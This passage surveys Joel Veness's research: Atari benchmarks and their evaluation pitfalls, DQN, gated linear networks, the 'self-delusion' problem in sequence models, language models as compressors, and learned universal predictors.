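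- Tug-of-war hashing squeezes a very long list of features into a short table of weights. Features that share a place in the table interfere with each other, so the method gives each one a random plus or minus sign, which makes the interference tend to cancel out.
- Quad-tree factorization predicts the next screen by dividing it into patches of different sizes. It is the closest of the three to Veness's earlier work, because it averages over possible divisions of the screen much as context tree weighting averages over trees.

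Machado, Bellemare and colleagues later showed the limits of such predictions in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017). In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a road, a quad-tree model made only small errors for the first 15 frames. Once the chicken had crossed, the model failed to update the score or return the chicken to the start, and some cars later disappeared from its predictions.

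### An intelligence test from theory

MC-AIXI had learned eight small problems, but its developers had picked the problems themselves. Veness and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, tried to derive a test from theory instead. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, started from a definition by Legg and Hutter, which gives an agent *π* the score

*Υ*(*π*) = Σ(*μ*) 2^−*K*(*μ*) · *V*(*π*, *μ*)

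The sum runs over all computable environments *μ*. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, and *K* is the length of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simple environments count most. AIXI gets the highest possible score. The main obstacle, according to *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011), is that nobody can compute *K* in general, so nobody can compute the score. Legg and Veness approximated it by generating random programs, with short ones more likely, and averaging an agent's rewards over the environments these programs define. They built a prototype and used it to score several agents.

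The result depends on the programming language, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that a mixture can put 99.9% of its weight on one chosen environment and still satisfy the definition of a universal mixture, so that environment can decide almost the whole score. Legg and Veness's test is therefore less neutral than its mathematical origin suggests. Random programs also seldom resemble tasks that matter to people.

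### The Arcade Learning Environment

Yavar Naddaf proposed in 2010 that an agent should be able to play arbitrary Atari games. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf, Veness and Bowling, 2013) turned this aim into a public platform for testing agents, known as ALE, with an interface to hundreds of games.

ALE is a layer of software around Stella, a program that imitates the console. At each step it gives the agent the current screen (an image of 160 × 210 pixels) and a reward equal to the change in the game's score. The agent responds with one of up to 18 joystick actions. A planning program can also save the state of the game, try moves and return to the saved state. ALE therefore suits both learning agents like MC-AIXI and planners like POMCP, which need a simulator.

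Success at one game is weak evidence of general ability, because the programmers may have built knowledge of that game into the program. This is much harder to do for dozens of games. Machado and colleagues add that Atari games are varied and challenging for people. They also note that independent developers wrote the games, so researchers could not design the tests to suit their own methods.

Adjusting a learning algorithm's settings, such as the step size, for each game is a subtler way to give an agent advice, because it supplies knowledge that the agent did not learn. Veness and colleagues had chosen some of MC-AIXI's settings separately for each problem. For ALE, Bellemare and colleagues chose the settings using five games (Asterix, Beam Rider, Freeway, Seaquest and Space Invaders) and then tested the agents on 50 others without further adjustment.

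Raw scores are hard to compare across games. Thirty points is an excellent result in Freeway and almost nothing in Beam Rider. Bellemare and colleagues therefore converted each score *s* to (*s* − low)/(high − low), taking the low and high values either from simple baselines, such as random play, or from the methods under comparison. If the methods score between 100 and 500 in a game, a score of 300 becomes 0.5. If a new method scores 900, the same 300 becomes 0.25, so scores converted this way are meaningful only within one set of methods. Because a few extreme games can dominate an average, Bellemare and colleagues also showed the share of games in which each method reached any given level.

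The first learning agents on the platform judged actions by a weighted sum of simple screen features, much as Meep judged chess positions.

### DeepMind and deep Q-networks

Veness had joined DeepMind, at least in part, by late 2012. The November 2012 version of *Partition Tree Weighting* lists him under both the University of Alberta and DeepMind Technologies. The ALE paper, published in June 2013, gives only his Alberta address, but papers often keep the affiliation under which the work began. The Chessprogramming wiki lists the Alberta post as lasting two years, so the two jobs probably overlapped. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. By May 2015, Oxford Talks listed both Veness and Bellemare under Google DeepMind, for a talk on their method "Compress and Control".

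Three months earlier, *Nature* had published *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*. Volodymyr Mnih was the first of its 19 authors and Veness the fifth, just ahead of Bellemare. Silver and Legg were also authors.

The paper describes the deep Q-network, or DQN, which estimates the value of each action, meaning the total reward to expect after taking it, with later rewards counting slightly less. A neural network calculates these values from the last few screens and learns its own features, whereas people had chosen all 1,812 features that Meep used.

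DQN learns in much the same way as temporal-difference learning. Suppose an action earns a reward of 1, the best action in the next state has an estimated value of 10, and each step of delay reduces a reward by 1%. The target is then 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9. If the network estimated 9, DQN adjusts the network's weights to bring the estimate closer to 10.9.

Because the target depends on the network's own estimates, errors can reinforce each other. DQN therefore calculates targets with a second copy of the network, which it updates less often. It also trains on random samples of past experience, because successive screens are too similar. It reduces every reward to −1, 0 or 1 so that the same settings can work in games with very different scores.

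Mnih and colleagues tested DQN on 49 Atari games, using the same network design and settings throughout. They reported that it performed comparably to a professional games tester, reaching more than 75% of the tester's score in 29 of the games. On his website, Bellemare credits their paper with making ALE popular.

### The 2017 review of ALE

Hundreds of papers had used ALE by 2017, often under different rules. Bellemare, Veness and Bowling co-wrote the review with Machado and two others. It criticized several common practices. Some researchers ended a training game when the agent lost a life, and others only when the game was over. Some adjusted settings on all the games, or even for each one, which defeated the purpose of setting some games aside for tuning. Mnih and colleagues, and many after them, reported the best version of an agent from any point in training, which hides cases where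 an agent learns to play well and then gets worse.

In their review, Machado and colleagues also found a fault in the 2013 ALE paper, in which every agent trained for a fixed number of games. Better agents survive longer in each game, so they got more practice. The researchers recommended measuring training in frames instead, and reporting the average score over the last games of training.

A more basic problem was that the Atari 2600 has no source of randomness, so the same actions always lead to the same result. An agent can score well by memorizing a sequence of moves without looking at the screen. Some of the reviewers had written a program called the Brute that does this, repeating the best sequence it has found and occasionally trying a random change. In an earlier test, it had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

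Their remedy was "sticky actions". In each frame, there is a 25% chance that the game repeats the previous action instead of the new one. A new action still takes effect within four frames more than 99% of the time, so a player who watches the screen can easily cope. But a memorized sequence with 20 changes of action has only a 0.3% chance of running exactly as planned. The table shows average scores after 50 million frames of training.

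| Game | Brute | Brute, sticky actions | DQN | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute's scores collapsed and DQN's barely changed, which is good evidence that DQN had learned to respond to the screen.

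Other results were less favorable to DQN. The original scores came from a single training run, so Machado and colleagues trained DQN five times on each of 60 games, for 200 million frames, or about 38 days of play. Its average score was highest at the end of training in only 35 games. A simpler method, which used a weighted sum of hand-designed features, did about as well overall, and each method scored higher in the same number of games. DQN's clearest advantage was therefore that it learned its own features. Learning them took time, and after 10 million frames DQN was ahead in fewer than 20% of the games.

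Neither method made much progress in Asteroids, Pitfall! or Tennis. In Pitfall!, random moves lose points more often than they gain them, and many simple agents learn to stand still.

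## Research at DeepMind on memory, prediction and sequence models

Mnih and colleagues trained a separate deep Q-network for each Atari game. A single network trained on one game and then another would probably have forgotten the first while learning the second, because new training overwrites the weights that an old skill depends on. This problem is called catastrophic forgetting. Veness was fourth of 14 authors on a well-known paper about it, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), led by James Kirkpatrick. The paper's method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), stores the weights learned on earlier tasks and penalizes changes to them, especially to the weights that mattered most for those tasks.

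### Gated linear networks

Veness also helped develop a kind of network that resists forgetting without such additions. The idea came from Matthew Mahoney's PAQ data compressors, which predict each bit of a file with a small neural network that learns as it processes the file. *Online Learning with Gated Linear Networks* (2017) showed that these compressors are special cases of a broader design, and Veness, Lattimore and colleagues developed that design into a general learning method in *Gated Linear Networks* (2019).

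Most neural networks learn by backpropagation. Only the final output has a target, and the algorithm works backward from the error there to find out how much each weight contributed. In a gated linear network, every neuron predicts the target itself, for example whether an image shows a 7. Its inputs are the predictions of the neurons in the layer below, which it combines as

odds = (odds₁)^*w*₁ × (odds₂)^*w*₂ × …

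where the odds of a probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*). Suppose two inputs give probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, or odds of 4 and 9, and both weights are 1/2. The combined odds are 2 × 3 = 6, a probability of 0.857. When the neuron receives the answer *x* (1 for yes, 0 for no), it adds *η*(*x* − *p*) ln(odds*ᵢ*) to each weight. If the answer is yes and the step size *η* is 0.1, the weights rise to 0.520 and 0.531, and the neuron would now give 0.869. The input that was more confident gains more weight.

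This update reduces the neuron's own log loss and needs no information from the layers above. The loss is convex in the weights, so learning can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, and the starting weights matter little.

With this rule alone, extra layers would be useless, because the whole network would reduce to the formula for a single neuron. Gating prevents this by giving each neuron several sets of weights and using the original input, called side information, to select one. In the usual version, fixed random planes divide the space of possible inputs, and the selection depends on which side of each plane the input lies. Four planes give 16 combinations, so the neuron needs 16 sets of weights. It uses and updates only the selected set. Similar inputs usually select the same weights, while inputs from a very different task mostly select others, so learning the new task should leave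 most of the old weights unchanged.

Veness and colleagues tested this on a sequence of eight tasks made from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each task scrambled the pixels of every image in its own fixed way. After each task, they measured how well the network still did on the earlier ones. With one pass through the data per task, the gated network beat EWC at learning new tasks and at remembering old ones. EWC did better than the gated network only when it had ten passes. A standard network without EWC did much worse than the gated one in all the tests. They plotted these results over ten random seeds but did not state the accuracies. Unlike the gated network, EWC must also be told when one task ends and the next begins.

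The two networks were matched only in their number of neurons, 1,260 each. Each gated neuron had 64 sets of weights, so the gated network had roughly 50 times as many weights. Some of its advantage may come from these extra weights, which gave it more room to keep the tasks apart.

Gated networks learn quickly, and they reached 98% accuracy on ordinary MNIST digits in a single pass. But their neurons do not learn features of their own, which was the clearest strength of deep Q-networks. Gated networks also compress data well. On black-and-white MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, the average log loss was about 114 bits per image, close to the best results at the time. Because the network learns as it processes the data, a decoder can repeat the same learning, and the compressed file does not have to include the weights. *Gaussian Gated Linear Networks* (Budden, Marblestone and colleagues,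 2020), with Veness as last author, extended the method from yes-or-no targets to numerical ones.

### Models that treat their own actions as evidence

By 2021, the success of language models had led researchers to use sequence models for acting as well as predicting. A simple method is to train a model on records of experts at work, then have it take the action it predicts an expert would take next. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explained why this can go wrong. Veness was the sixth of its 19 authors. The first five belonged to DeepMind's Safety Analysis team, and the other 14, including Veness, worked elsewhere in the company.

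Their example has two boxes, one with a prize and the other with a frog, and each arrangement is equally likely. An expert who knows the arrangement always opens the box with the prize. A model is trained on records that contain only which box the expert opened and what was inside. It predicts that the expert will open box 1 with probability 1/2, and once the expert does, it correctly predicts a prize with certainty. If the model has to choose instead and picks box 1 at random, it again predicts a prize with certainty, because the opened box in its records always held the prize. The correct probability is 1/2. Ortega and colleagues called this error a self-delusion.

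The expert's choice is evidence of where the prize is because the prize's location determined that choice. The location did not determine the model's own choice. The remedy is to treat the model's choice as an intervention, a term from causal reasoning for a change imposed from outside. The model can then learn from the results of its actions without treating the actions themselves as evidence.

A second example, a bandit problem with five arms, shows how a delusion can persist despite contrary evidence. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model starts with a probability of 1/5 that arm 3 is best, pulls it first and wins nothing. If the model treats its pull as the expert's, it compares 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.03 for arm 3 with 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.06 for the other four together, so the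 probability rises to 1/3 despite the failure. If it treats the pull as an intervention, it leaves out the expert's pull probabilities, 0.6 and 0.1. It then compares 0.05 with 0.6, and the probability falls to 1/13.

Ortega and colleagues reported three runs of 20 rounds for each method. When the model treated its own actions as evidence, it pulled a bad arm 19 times in one run and won five times. It settled on another bad arm in a second run and found the best arm only in the third. When it treated its actions as interventions, it tried more arms early and favored the best one by the end of each run. Three runs can only illustrate the effect, but the calculation explains why it happens. MC-AIXI had avoided the problem by using its actions only as context.

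The remedy is harder to apply when a neural network has to learn everything from examples. Ordinary training is enough for observations, because the network predicts what comes next and is scored by log loss. For actions, the network predicts what an expert who knows the hidden facts of the task would do, then takes its own action. The expert reveals the right action for that situation, and the network's prediction is scored against it by log loss. The history records the network's action, not the expert's.

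This requires an expert who can respond during training, and recordings cannot replace one. If the network opens box 2 and the recorded expert opened box 1, the recording does not contain what would have happened next. Switching to another recording that begins with box 2 does not help, because the prize may have been somewhere else in that one. More recordings do not solve the problem either. Ortega and colleagues left open how to learn from recordings alone, saying only that it would require assumptions about the hidden facts.

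The argument also covers chatbots, where the user's words are observations and the model's own words are actions. The paper opens with an imagined fast-food chatbot that keeps returning to cheeseburgers after a customer has corrected it. But it reports no experiments on language models, and it notes that the delusion has little effect when the observations reveal enough about the task. Researchers still study the question in the theory of AIXI. Suwandi cites a 2025 result by Wyeth and Hutter that a universal predictor of whole transcripts, including actions, can lose guarantees that a mixture over environments has.

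### Language models as compressors

Arithmetic coding turns good predictions into short files, so training a language model to reduce its log loss also trains it to compress. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and narrows it with each symbol, keeping a share equal to the symbol's predicted probability. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the word AIXI. The first letter, A, has probability 0.45 and narrows the interval to 0–0.45. The next letter, I, has probability 0.6 after an A and narrows it to 0.09–0.36. After the last letter, seven bits are enough to identify the interval and therefore the word.

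The link between prediction and compression goes back to Claude Shannon in 1948. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) recounts that Mahoney proposed text compression as a test of intelligence in 1999, and that Hutter founded a prize for compressing Wikipedia in 2006. Delétang and 11 colleagues, with Veness as last author, applied the test to large language models. They used one gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, small grayscale image patches and recorded speech. Their main model was Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters (weights), trained on text. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original.

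| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Added if the model's size counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip (general) | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | almost nothing |
| LZMA2 (general) | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | almost nothing |
| PNG (for images) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | almost nothing |
| FLAC (for audio) | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | almost nothing |
| Small transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 0.7 |
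| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,000 |

The paper's abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% on images and 16.4% on speech. By either set of figures, Chinchilla, which was trained on text, compressed images better than PNG and speech better than FLAC. It saw only 2,048 bytes at a time, while the standard programs in the table could work on the whole file. Its weights stayed fixed, so it had to pick up the patterns of each piece from the bytes it had already seen. The small transformer (a transformer is the type of neural network behind most language models) had trained only on Wikipedia, and it made the images and speech more than twice as large.

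The last column reflects the main objection, which is that nobody can decompress the file without the model. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, and on these figures it would need about 950 gigabytes of similar text before its total beat LZMA2's. Delétang and colleagues reported this problem themselves and pointed out that, for any given amount of data, enlarging the model beyond a certain size makes the total worse. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) also accepts that, strictly, the parameters should count.

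Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, tried to meet the objection by using models small enough to save more space than they took up. Veness was the third of four authors. They trained transformers of 0.8 to 40 megabytes on 165 gigabytes of text, images, audio or a mixture, then compressed one gigabyte of each type from sources not used in training. With the model's size included, their best result on audio was 49% of the original size, compared with 54% for FLAC and 51% for a transformer by Fabrice Bellard, which learns from the file as it compresses and, like a gated linear network, does not need to store its weights. This audio was harder to compress than the speech in the earlier test, so the percentages from the two tests are not comparable. The small transformers also beat the standard compressors on text and images if they had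 been trained on that type of data.

The small models failed on types of data they had not seen, which is where Chinchilla's results had been most surprising. Training on several types of data didn't produce general skill either. A model trained on 33 gigabytes of text compressed text better than one trained on 82.5 gigabytes of text and the same amount of another type of data. The small models were also far slower than standard compressors, though Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues wanted to study what the models learn, not to build a practical tool. Their answer to the objection therefore works for familiar types of data, but it leaves open whether a large model's broader ability would be worth its size on any realistic amount of data.

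### Universal predictors and rare environments

AIXI predicts using Solomonoff induction, which favors explanations with short programs. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that good compression, or low log loss, is too weak a test of whether a model approximates this method, because any capable predictor exploits statistical regularities.

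*Learning Universal Predictors*, a 2024 paper by Jordi Grau-Moya and ten co-authors, with Veness listed last, took a more direct approach by training networks on the output of randomly generated programs of limited length and running time. The network's input doesn't identify the program that produced a sequence, so the network gets the lowest average log loss by weighing all the programs that could have produced it, as a Bayesian mixture does. With perfect training and ever looser limits on the programs, its predictions would approach those of Solomonoff induction.

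Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, worked out how much imperfect training can worsen predictions. Suppose an environment with a prior weight of one in a million always produces the same sequence of bits, and the sequence's opening also has a probability of one in a million under the mixture. The ideal predictor's squared errors in this environment add up to at most about 14. If its next 10,000 predictions after that opening are replaced with 50/50 predictions, average log loss rises by at most 10,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.01 bits, because training almost never reaches the opening. In the rare environment, however, the change adds 5,000 to the bound on total squared error, or 1/2 for each prediction.

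In general, if a predictor's log loss is *η* bits above the ideal, its extra error in an environment of weight *w* can be as large as a constant times *η*/*w*. The extra error is only proportional to *η* when averaged over environments weighted by how common they were in training. A predictor can therefore do very well on average and still fail badly in a rare environment. Li and Teng proved that such predictors exist, but did not find this fault in Grau-Moya's networks. Their results also support adding training examples of rare but important tasks as a partial remedy. Suwandi showed that, for agents, the penalty can multiply when both the environment and the agent's actions were rare in training.

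### Supervision, chess and current position

Elliot Catt, the doctoral student of Veness and Hutter, later co-wrote *Language Modeling Is Compression* and *Learning Universal Predictors*. In the thesis, Catt also named Laurent Orseau as a supervisor and thanked Veness for "tireless supervision, which would often stretch out past work hours". One chapter, based on a paper by Catt, Hutter and Veness, describes a way to give agents the same small set of actions for every task, using a language model and arithmetic coding in reverse. The next chapter applies this to "Compress and Control", a method by Veness, Bellemare and three others that uses compression to estimate how much reward a policy will earn.

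Veness returned to chess with *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), which had ten authors, with Anian Ruoss first and Veness ninth. Amortized planning means doing the heavy computation during training so that a quick prediction can replace it later. The aim is similar to that of Meep, which learned to reproduce the results of its own searches.

The small-transformer paper, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, lists Veness at Google DeepMind and is the latest dated evidence of his position. CSAuthors, a bibliography, lists at least 47 publications from 2007 to 2025, though it includes two versions of several papers. General searches for his name find no interview or signed statement on the risks of AI.
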